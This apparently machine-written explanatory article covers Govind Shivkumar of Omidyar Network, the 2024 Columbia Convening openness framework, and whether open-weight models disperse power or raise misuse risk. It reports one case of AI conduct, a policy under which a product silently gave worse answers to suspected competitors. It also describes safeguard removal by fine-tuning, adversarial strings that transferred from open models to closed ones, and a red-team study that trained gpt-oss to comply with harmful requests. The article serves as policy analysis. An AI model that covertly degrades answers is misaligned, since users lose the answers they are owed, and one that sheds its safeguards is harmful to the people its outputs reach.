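# Govind Shivkumar on openness, AI safety and the concentration of power

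## Who is Govind Shivkumar, and what has he said about open AI?

Govind Shivkumar is a director at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. He handles investments in AI companies there, as well as grants for open source software and public interest AI. With Adrien Basdevant, Camille François and colleagues, he co-wrote *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a paper on what "open" can mean for large AI models. The paper is part of a long-running debate over whether the companies that build such models should let anyone download them. Supporters think open release spreads power over AI beyond a handful of firms, while critics worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies are in circulation.

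### Weights, open and closed

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as a snapshot of the web, and that others can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots run on foundation models. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples.

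With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. Everyone else sends requests to the developer's service, or to a partner's, and gets answers. The developer can watch for misuse, change the terms or cut a customer off. Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer may or may not also publish the training data and code, and cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

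Open source AI is a stricter label, borrowed from software, where a programmer's source code lets other people see why a program behaves as it does and change it. AI models have no obvious equivalent. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the source code should be the training data, which produces the weights, or the weights themselves, which developers can modify directly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, wants people to be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. In 2023 it objected when Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, because the licence restricted what people could do with the weights they downloaded. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) says the definition is still unsettled but advises the EU to adopt the Initiative's version now as a minimum requirement for funding.

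### From banking to open source

Shivkumar came to technology from finance. He earned a commerce degree at the University of Mumbai, qualified as a chartered accountant and began as an analyst at Citigroup. He then joined Unitus Capital, where he worked on the stock market flotation of the Indian microlender SKS, according to Project Liberty's speaker biography *Govind Shivkumar* (2024). He also managed investments for LGT, a private banking and asset management group. By October 2020, when he appeared on Liminal's podcast episode *Omidyar Network* (2020), he was a principal at Omidyar Network, and his subject was digital identity.

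Shivkumar set up the open source practice at Omidyar Network, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Govind Shivkumar*. The practice funds groups that maintain, secure or study open source code, including the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and Code for Science and Society. He also helped found the Open Source Policy Network at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and played a significant part in founding MOSIP, an open source system that governments use to build national digital identity schemes. According to Carnegie, 14 countries are implementing it. One attraction of such a system is that a government need not depend on a single supplier who owns the code. People make a similar argument for open AI models, though Shivkumar does not seem to have drawn that parallel in public.

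His main post now is at Omidyar Network. Omidyar Network's *Govind Shivkumar* lists his title as Director, Programs, and his duties as for-profit investments in late-stage AI and emerging technology companies and funds, plus grants in open source, data governance and public interest AI. He is also a nonresident scholar in technology and international affairs at Carnegie. His place on MOSIP's executive committee is a little less certain. Carnegie's profile lists him as a current member, but it still places him in Omidyar Network's Responsible Technology programme and looks older than Omidyar Network's profile, which doesn't mention MOSIP.

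### The 2024 paper

The paper came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on 29 February 2024. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics invited more than 40 people. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists Shivkumar as a participant. The participants agreed that openness in some form was valuable, but on little else. Some wanted developers to release models in stages. Others cared more about openness elsewhere in the AI stack, meaning the layers of an AI system from chips and cloud through data, code and weights to the finished product. Others wanted every part to be as open as possible.

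A smaller group drafted a background document, the workshop debated a framework, and sixteen people signed the result in May. Six of them listed Mozilla or its company Mozilla.ai as an affiliation. The others included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation and Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative. No passage is marked as Shivkumar's, and we can infer little about how much he wrote from his being listed fifteenth, because the list is roughly alphabetical after the first three names.

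Basdevant and colleagues thought the debate about "open sourcing" AI had been either too general or too fixed on single technical attributes. They start from four tenets:

- People should consider openness both for the model and for the whole system around it, including the infrastructure it runs on and the product that users see.
- Openness takes different forms, so there is room for separate terms such as open data, open weights and open science, and for separate standards to go with them.
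- The field needs better agreement on the benefits and risks of opening each component, and on how to do it.
- Safety must be a core consideration, and looking at the model alone will not settle it, since a deployed system can add both safeguards and risks.

The framework centres on the three things a developer produces in building a model, which are datasets, code and weights. Three sets of attributes apply to all of them, namely documentation, safeguards and licensing. A developer can open any of these to a greater or lesser degree, and opening each one is useful for something different.

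| Part of the map | What it includes | What openness there allows |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Training text, fine-tuning examples, human preference data, test questions | Studying bias in the data; checking test results |
| Code | Programs for preparing data, training, fine-tuning and running the model | Retraining on other data; cheaper adaptation and use |
| Weights | Final weights, copies saved during training, fine-tuned and compressed versions | Adapting the model to other tasks and languages; studying its internals |
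| Documentation | Origins of the data, model cards, evaluations, impact assessments | Judging whether a model suits a given use |
| Safeguards | Staged release, usage policies, trained refusals, filters | Testing how well the protections hold |
| Licensing | Separate terms for data, model and code | Knowing what the law permits |

Such a map might be useful because people call very different releases "open", including Llama 2 and Pythia. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under its own licence but kept the training data private. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a family of 16 models. For each model, it provided 154 copies of the weights saved at different points in training, and tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training data. An outside researcher who wants to know how a model developed a behaviour during training can do far more with Pythia.

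The paper is descriptive, and Basdevant and colleagues write that they deliberately offer no definitive list of requirements for openness. They leave setting standards to others, such as the Linux Foundation with its three-tier Model Openness Framework. This probably explains how Maffulli, whose organisation had rejected the label for Llama 2, and LeCun, whose employer had applied it, could sign the same text. Shivkumar's signature therefore shows only that he endorsed a way of sorting the question, which people with quite different answers also endorsed.

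The text does favour openness in places, though. In the first paragraph, the sixteen cite a joint statement that Mozilla had organised the previous October and write that openness "must continue to be defended as a global priority". They also list competition among the benefits of openness, and argue that openness could still matter for competition even where somebody challenges it on security. But they concede that the cost of computing can leave influence with well-resourced labs even when models are open, and they list as an unsolved problem that people can strip the guardrails from a model once they have its weights. Shivkumar therefore signed a qualified case for openness. Concentrated power comes up mostly in passing, as in a summary of the researcher Irene Solaiman's 2023 scale, which has six levels of release from fully closed to fully open. The summary presents the choice as a tension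 "between concentrating power and mitigating risks".

### His own words

Shivkumar has said almost nothing on his own about open AI models. He appears to have published no solo essay on the subject, and his individual statements are about open source software or digital public infrastructure, the basic public systems for identity, payments and data exchange.

The clearest quotation is from January 2023, when Omidyar Network paid for a project on securing open source software. "The safety of the open-source system cannot be emphasized enough," Shivkumar said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST announces new support from Omidyar Network to develop a framework* (2023), pointing out that power grids, hospitals and phones all depend on such software. The project's case study was Log4j, a widely used piece of free code in which a serious flaw had been found. The worry was that volunteers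 and underfunded maintainers leave holes that attackers find. The quotation shouldn't be applied to open-weight models, because their critics worry about who is using a model, which may be working exactly as its makers intended.

In his longest solo piece, *Growing demand for digital public infrastructure requires coordinated investment*, Shivkumar (2021) argued that governments and donors should build digital systems before the next emergency, with safeguards for inclusion, trust, competition, security and privacy. He wrote that creating systems that affect a whole society without putting ethics first was "a fool's errand at best". He did not discuss AI models or what to do when competition and security conflict.

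His talks add little about open AI. The agenda in OpenForum Europe's *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2023* lists him on a panel about the priorities of open source funders, alongside Behlendorf, later his co-author. In November 2024 he spoke at the Washington summit of Project Liberty, which campaigns for a better internet. Neither organiser seems to have published a text of his remarks. His podcast with The Fletcher Forum, a student-run journal at Tufts University, *Open Source Communities in the DPI Ecosystem*, was about how open source communities should govern and pay for themselves.

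### What his employer has said

Omidyar Network has been much more outspoken, particularly about power. In its main statement, *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (September 2023), the organisation declared that power over technology should not sit with a few, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy". It promised to support alternatives such as public options and open source infrastructure, though openness is a small part of its plan compared with legislation, audits, liability and a stronger voice for workers. It also warned that, by most accounts, society had two to three years, which have now passed, before the models became too sophisticated and too embedded to inspect or manage.

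Two months later OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anamitra Deb, then managing director for responsible technology and Shivkumar's senior colleague, responded in *Open AI saga raises important questions about the future of generative AI*. Deb called it "a recipe for disaster" that so few people in Silicon Valley held so much power, and objected that AI start-ups depended on a few large companies for money, cloud services, computing and customers. Deb proposed wider participation in decisions and public commitments on safety that civil society could audit, but did not propose open models.

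On 5 December 2023, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for work on generative AI. One of its three aims was to promote competition and address the concentration of power, partly by exploring open source and public option models. Grantees under this aim included AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, and Economic Security Project Action, which was to draw up proposals for publicly available AI. A spokesperson told Axios, for its *Scoop*, that worry about highly concentrated AI markets had motivated the programme. The same report describes the programme as putting immediate harms ahead of existential ones, a preference Omidyar Network's focus groups had also expressed.

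These are the organisation's views. Shivkumar works there and spends its money, so he presumably has no strong objection to them, but none of the three statements carries his name. The grants do show how close he is to one side of the debate. Omidyar Network has supported AI Now, EleutherAI, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Institute for Security and Technology, and all four had people at the Columbia Convening.

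### EleutherAI and Anthropic

Omidyar Network lists both EleutherAI and Anthropic among Shivkumar's recent investments, though the two differ sharply on openness. EleutherAI publishes training data, code and models for anyone to use and works on safeguards for open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to Claude and does not release its weights. EleutherAI is a non-profit, so the "investment" in it must be a grant. Omidyar Network has also planned to support open training datasets through EleutherAI, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Omidyar Network*.

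Omidyar Network's stake in Anthropic was tiny. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in early 2024, Omidyar Network put in $1.5 million, the Ford Foundation $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they got just under 250,000 shares at about $30 each, of which Omidyar Network got just under 50,000. The three foundations accounted for less than 1% of the $884 million sale. Amazon had paid $4 billion for its stake. Mike Kubzansky, then chief executive of Omidyar Network, said "we're under no illusions" about the influence this would buy.

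Omidyar Network (2024) cited safety and corporate governance as its reasons. Kubzansky praised Anthropic's commitment to transparency, accountability and safety. The organisation liked the written constitution that guides Claude, which drew on input from 1,000 Americans, and the trust that oversees some of Anthropic's board seats. After the trouble at OpenAI, it hoped that shareholders with a social mission would help hold Anthropic to its priorities. It did not mention closed weights, either as a drawback or as a safety measure.

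Shivkumar's part in this is unclear. ImpactAlpha reports that Kubzansky approached Anthropic and then telephoned the other foundations himself, and the Milken Institute's *Mike Kubzansky* also credits him with leading the group. Shivkumar may have analysed the deal, or he may only have taken charge of the shares afterwards. His holding both investments counts against the idea that he would only put money into open models. It is about equally consistent with his seeing a place for both kinds of developer, thinking a shareholder can do some good inside a closed company, or looking after a position his chief executive chose.

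## Can open models loosen the hold of a few companies on AI?

The paper that Shivkumar signed lists competition among the benefits of openness but contains little about how openness would increase it. The usual argument starts from the cost of training. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that a developer spends a lot to train a model and very little each time somebody uses it. The average cost of an answer falls as more customers use the model, so a large developer can undercut a small one. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff also keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one supplier, or a very small number, can serve everybody more cheaply than many could.

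Whoever controls access to such a model sets the price and the terms. Customers write their software around the developer's API, the interface their programs use to send requests to the model, so switching to another developer becomes expensive. When OpenAI changed the API for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

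When a model's weights can be downloaded, a customer who dislikes the developer's terms can keep using the model without the developer. A rival company can sell access to the same model, or build a product on it, without paying to train one. Even customers who stay with a closed model might gain, because its developer has to worry about losing them.

### Market share and power

All of this applies most directly to market concentration, where a few firms hold most of a market. Concentration of power is a broader complaint that a few firms or people decide how AI is built, who may use it and on what terms.

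In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gives an example of the second. Anthropic had adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski was bothered less by the policy than by the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

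More competition wouldn't necessarily fix that. Five closed developers, each with a fifth of the market, could all adopt the same rule, and a researcher who needed a leading model would have to accept it. A company might also supply most of the world's downloaded weights but have little control over how people use them. Market share is therefore only a rough guide to power, and open weights could plausibly reduce one more than the other.

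### A small firm changes models

Suppose a firm with twelve employees summarises insurance claims. It sends each claim to a closed model and pays by the token, a small chunk of text. Then the developer retires the version the firm spent months testing. The firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on a few thousand of its old summaries, checks the results against claims it has already handled, and rents a server to run it.

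| Layer of the AI stack | What the firm now controls | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Which chips to rent or buy | A few chip makers and their prices |
| Cloud | Which provider to use, and when to leave | A market that three companies dominate |
| Data | Its clients' claims and its own fine-tuning examples | Training data that the developer chose and probably hasn't published |
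| Code | Its own software for fine-tuning and running the model | Free tools that other people maintain |
| Weights | A copy that nobody can withdraw | The developer's training choices, licence and next release |
| Product | Filters, interface, records and the timing of updates | Its own staff, when something breaks |

The firm has gained most in the lower half of the table and least in chips and cloud. Brookings estimates that the three largest cloud companies hold roughly two-thirds of world capacity.

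Anyone who builds on an open model also has less control over it than it seems. A programmer can rewrite any line of open source software, but fine-tuning only adjusts what the developer has already trained. Slater and Masiello (2023) argue in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?* that everyone who builds on Meta's LLaMA has to accept Meta's original design choices. Those choices are also hard to inspect. None of the sixteen notable open-weight releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

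The move may not save the firm money overall. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 the best open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index of ability, at 30% of the price. If the firm had been paying Anthropic $10,000 a month, it would save about $84,000 a year, which might be just enough to pay an engineer to maintain the new system. Models that run on modest hardware are weaker. The best model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best for a single chip was 23 points below.

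Many developers seem to use open models without getting them into production. In Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The most common complaints were computing costs, security and compliance, and maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

### What the Columbia Convening said about hardware

The 2024 paper's concession about computing costs applies to firms like this one. Basdevant and colleagues write that adapting a large model to a specialised field can take a substantial investment in GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so openness "does not necessarily solve the challenges of concentrated access". Shivkumar signed the paper, so this cautious statement is the nearest he comes to a position on whether open models disperse power.

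The meeting also produced a policy document, *Policy Readout* (Tiwari, 2024). It records a hope among participants that openness could be an "antidote" to market consolidation, and lists lower costs and less dependence on a single vendor among the benefits of openness. But the recommendations go well beyond releasing weights. They call for governments to update antitrust law for digital markets and AI, pay for open research that serves the public, and widen access to computing through supercomputing centres and partnerships with cloud companies. Tiwari adds that such spending should avoid entrenching the established cloud companies, which seems a real danger if a government buys researchers credits from the three largest. Shivkumar neither wrote nor reviewed the readout, so its recommendations shouldn't be attributed to him.

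### Openness as a way to entrench power

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that openness can make the concentration of power worse, not just that it is insufficient to fix it. Their paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, is probably the most serious challenge to the argument that openness disperses power. West works at AI Now, which Omidyar Network funds, so the challenge comes partly from within Shivkumar's own circle of grantees.

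Widder and colleagues argue that when a large company releases a model, other people build on its technology and so adopt its standards. Outside developers find faults, write tools and adapt the model, and the company can use their work in its own products without paying them. It can also use open source's good reputation when it lobbies. Widder and colleagues say they wrote the paper because many of the loudest calls to exempt open source AI from regulation were coming from the companies it was supposed to threaten. Those calls would be odd if the companies expected open models to break their hold on AI.

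The most open systems let outsiders audit, reuse and extend them, and Widder and colleagues call such systems a necessary condition for a level playing field. But they complain that even non-commercial projects that publish everything usually rent their computing from large technology companies, and that few organisations can afford to train a large model or serve it to millions of people.

Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, repeated the charge more sharply, calling open source AI "narrative arbitrage". By this Whittaker means that its promoters borrow the reputation for decentralising power that open source software earned. Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, accepts that an open-weight model can be useful to a business that has to keep its data on its own premises. Signal itself uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them. West,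 in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, says that opening the weights allows little more than "tinkering at the edges", and would rather see antitrust enforcement, the separation of cloud businesses from their owners' other interests, and regulation like that applied to public utilities.

Some recent behaviour fits this account well. Amazon, which released the weights of its model Ergo in December 2026, rents out computing, so it can earn money whenever a customer runs Ergo or another open-weight model on its servers. The chip maker Nvidia campaigns for open models. Artzi (2026) notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many buyers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

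### Browsers, phones and public AI

Slater, who had spent 15 years on Google's public policy team, and Masiello had taken a middle position two months before Widder and colleagues published. They cited two software cases. Firefox pushed the browser market forward and gave people another choice, yet most people still use the products of a few companies. Android is open source, but Google keeps a great deal of control over its development, and governments have brought antitrust claims over how Google uses its position. An open alternative can therefore restrain dominant companies without displacing them, but it may also belong to one of them.

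Slater and Masiello thought the outcome in AI would depend on whether smaller organisations could make models that were good enough for most purposes. If they could, it might not matter much that large companies had the best ones. They also warned that a market could become concentrated again around services built on free models. Their argument only partly answers Widder and colleagues, because it gives a reason to expect lower prices and more choice, but no reason to expect anyone to reduce the cloud companies' control.

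In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) accept most of the objection. They write that weights on their own are "inert", because somebody still has to pay for chips, further training and a usable product. Companies such as Meta can also stop releasing models whenever they like. They therefore argue that governments, universities and other public bodies should run open models as a service, with public money for everyday use as well as for training.

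Public AI has precedents. More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a model that writes in 46 human languages, on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth about €3 million. A Swiss public consortium has since trained a national model and published its weights, data and code. But few people have chosen non-commercial models like these. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 one version of Meta's Llama had 6 million monthly downloads, against 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a comparable model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They also admit that Meta and other corporate developers would gain if the public paid to run open models. Public AI would make access more secure, but at anything like current budgets it would probably not produce a rival to the leading developers.

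### How far behind are open-weight models?

If Slater and Masiello were right to focus on "good enough", the size of the gap matters a lot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the date a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score and the date the open-weight model was released. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

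Open-weight developers have therefore kept pace with a fast-moving frontier since 2024, without clearly catching up. The gap may be larger than these figures suggest, because closed developers could have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. It also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in computer security.

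Someone summarising insurance claims loses little by using a model that is three months behind the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Customers who don't need the newest model now have a real option to leave the leading companies.

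### Who uses them, and what they pay

Customers have begun to switch to open models. MIT Sloan reports that from May to September 2025, closed models handled close to 80% of tokens and earned nearly 96% of revenue on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. By August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models there were open-weight. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August, and heise online (2026) put their share above 70% in October. Among Databricks' business customers, their share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to company figures relayed in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026).

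None of these figures measures open models' share of the whole market, but the shift towards open models is clear enough. OpenRouter carries about 1% of world spending on running AI models, and it attracts people who like to switch between models. Nathan Lambert, who signed the 2024 paper alongside Shivkumar, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). The Databricks figure is probably the most informative, because Databricks' customers are businesses that had mostly been using closed models months earlier.

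Spending has shifted to open-weight models much less than usage has. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that these models handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's service in August but received only 14% of estimated spending. Closed models received 86% of the spending for 44% of the tokens, so an average closed-model token cost nearly eight times as much as an open-weight one. Customers apparently still think closed models are worth a large premium for some work.

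Prices have fallen steeply overall. Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 costs roughly a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. Open models don't account for all of the decline, since chips and methods have improved and closed developers compete with one another. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's service fell 23.2% in August, but some of that drop may only reflect customers moving to cheaper models.

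DeepSeek's price rise of 16 August 2026 may be better evidence. The company raised its charges for the text its models produce by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. Its customers could look for another company to run the same weights, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay more or change models. Some of these alternative companies are now large. Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API in late March.

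### Has power spread, or has it moved?

Training has since become far more expensive. Slater and Masiello cited reported costs of over $4 million for GPT-3 and over $100 million for GPT-4. Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new leading model in the billions, and nobody can enter the market at that level by downloading weights.

The companies releasing strong open-weight models have changed since Widder and colleagues wrote, when the obvious example was Meta. In August 2026 Chinese developers had built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at 942 million by February, against 476 million for Meta's Llama. It also describes a Chinese government directive that promotes open-weight releases as a way to win users abroad. This shift weakens the claim that openness mainly serves American technology giants.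 But it gives little support to the idea that openness puts AI in the hands of small organisations, since Alibaba is also a giant and the Chinese government is itself a concentrated power.

Artzi raises the further worry of who will keep paying to train models that their makers give away, and notes the disputed accusation that Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of closed ones. If that is true, the supply of good open models depends on continued spending by the same companies whose power those models are supposed to limit.

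So power over how AI is used has spread to some extent. Businesses can switch, hosting companies can compete, and public institutions can run models on their own machines under their own laws. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models, emphasises this last benefit. Power over which models exist has mostly moved from one group of large or well-funded companies to a slightly larger group that includes several Chinese companies. Control of chips and cloud computing remains about as concentrated as before.

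The spread is also fragile, because a downloaded model can be kept indefinitely but soon falls behind newer ones. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that most traffic on Vercel's service goes to models less than two months old. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the insurance firm could go on summarising claims as before, but anyone who needed to stay near the frontier would have to fall back on Ergo, which is about three months further behind, or return to a closed model.

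## Is releasing model weights compatible with safety?

The insurance firm benefits from open weights largely because nobody can take its copy away, and a fraudster gets the same benefit. Basdevant and colleagues, in a paper that Shivkumar signed, answer that safety depends on the whole system and its setting, not just the model.

One reason is that a model usually can't tell good uses from bad. An accountant and a thief might use identical words to request a polite email reminding a colleague to open the attached invoice. An email provider is much better placed to stop the thief because it can see when a day-old account sends the same message to 4,000 strangers. Car and aircraft engineers already think this way, as Paris and Rismani (2025) explain in *When Openness Fails*. A self-driving car is safe only if its software and brakes work properly together and somebody enforces limits such as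 stopping distance.

Safeguards can therefore sit at many layers, but some of them depend on the goodwill of whoever has the weights.

| Safeguard | Who controls it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | The developer, though users can try to teach the model what it missed |
| Trained refusals | Anyone able to fine-tune the model |
| Filters on requests and answers | Whoever runs the model |
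| Usage policy | The developer on paper, with little means of enforcing it |
| Monitoring and blocking users | Hosting companies, but nobody when a model runs on a private machine |
| Spam filters, removal of illegal images | Email providers, social media platforms and the police, as before |

A hospital running an open model has every reason to keep the refusals, filters and monitoring, but a criminal who downloads the same model will build a system without them. The sixteen signatories left this problem unsolved. The argument about whole systems is therefore much more convincing for accidents and careless use than for deliberate misuse. Against a determined attacker, it has to rely on what the developer left out of the training data and on defences in the outside world.

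### The case against releasing the most capable models

Five months before the Columbia Convening, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, published the main statement of the opposing view. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm. They also thought that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough for the worst harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

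Their three main reasons were that release is irreversible, the developer can't see what people do with their copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. They noted that deleting a single line of code removed one image model's safety filter. Fine-tuning takes more skill, but it can remove trained refusals and add dangerous abilities.

An attacker also avoids most of the cost of building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour.

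Releasing one model's weights can even weaken the safeguards of other models. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private.

Seger and colleagues thought it misleading to compare open models with open source software, which people who favour openness often say is safer because more people can find its flaws. A software patch usually fixes a flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it quickly. Many faults in a model can't yet be fixed so completely, and the developer can't force an update onto a downloaded copy. Some users won't want the update, since a safety update often stops a model doing something it used to do. Seger and colleagues concluded that openness would tend to favour attackers, but they called this conclusion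 tentative because the balance between attackers and defenders varies with the model and the threat.

### Other ways to share a model

Seger and colleagues granted that openness has three large benefits: outsiders can test a model, more people can improve it, and control over AI spreads. They argued that developers could get much of this in other ways:

- Staged release, in which the developer offers increasingly powerful versions through its own service and watches how people use each one.
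- Research access, through a service that lets approved researchers fine-tune and inspect a model, or through a download restricted to people the developer has vetted.
- Outside audits, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.
- Bounties for members of the public who report safety problems. An OpenAI trial with $20,000 in prizes drew more than 1,500 entries, though they added little to what its own testers had found.

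All of these leave the developer in charge. It can choose a friendly auditor or turn away a critical researcher, the sort of discretion Konwinski objected to. Seger and colleagues saw the problem and suggested that an independent body might decide which researchers get access.

They conceded that open models spread control by letting far more people build and adapt applications. But they thought openness did little to give the public a say in how companies develop AI, and preferred regulation, public deliberation and more democratic company boards. They also pointed out that releasing a model is itself a consequential decision, which a private company normally makes alone. That seems right, and it complicates the idea that openness and concentrated power are opposites, since Meta decided for everyone that the risk was acceptable when it released Llama 2.

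### How much does an open model add?

Two days before the Convening, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) answered in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers had mostly failed to measure the danger properly. Shivkumar was not a co-author, but four people who were, including Kapoor and Maffulli, also signed the Convening's paper.

Their test is marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. A model that describes a dangerous germ adds little if an encyclopaedia describes it just as well. The test has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues worked through for sexual images that people fake of others without their consent:

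1. **Identify the threat.** The people making the images are mostly individuals or online groups, and their victims are public figures or people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People faked such images with photo-editing software long before open models. One automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them. But the software runs on ordinary computers and is already widespread.
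4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no technical skill can then use it. Closed developers can block such requests. Real victims have already come forward.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Nobody can recall the general models, some of which run on a phone. Platforms and police can still pursue the specially tuned versions and the images themselves.
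6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models had strong safeguards, people could go on using the old ones, and images could spread through encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerably to this risk. They concluded the opposite about automated searches for software flaws, because defenders can use the same tools and have better access to their own systems. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's. But they reached their conclusion about software flaws in February 2024, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

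Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' paper. They found that its discussion of cyberattacks neither set out the existing risk nor gave evidence that open models would increase it. They added that an incomplete analysis might still be right.

The test is less useful for deciding whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues admit that it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. But it makes vague warnings easier to check, and it shows that "open models are dangerous" may be true for some threats but not others.

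### Have better models changed the answer?

The most careful experiments have been in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence.

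Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and generally got further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

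This is reassuring, but less so than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models were closed, but they ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much an equally capable open-weight model would have helped a beginner in the summer of 2025, though models have improved a great deal since.

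Results on computer-based tasks look more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 comparison of novices with and without AI, access to models raised accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Good answers evidently don't give beginners practical laboratory skills. They might be more useful to people who already work in a laboratory, but neither study of novices tested this.

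OpenAI studied the risks of open weights before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 practice puzzles.

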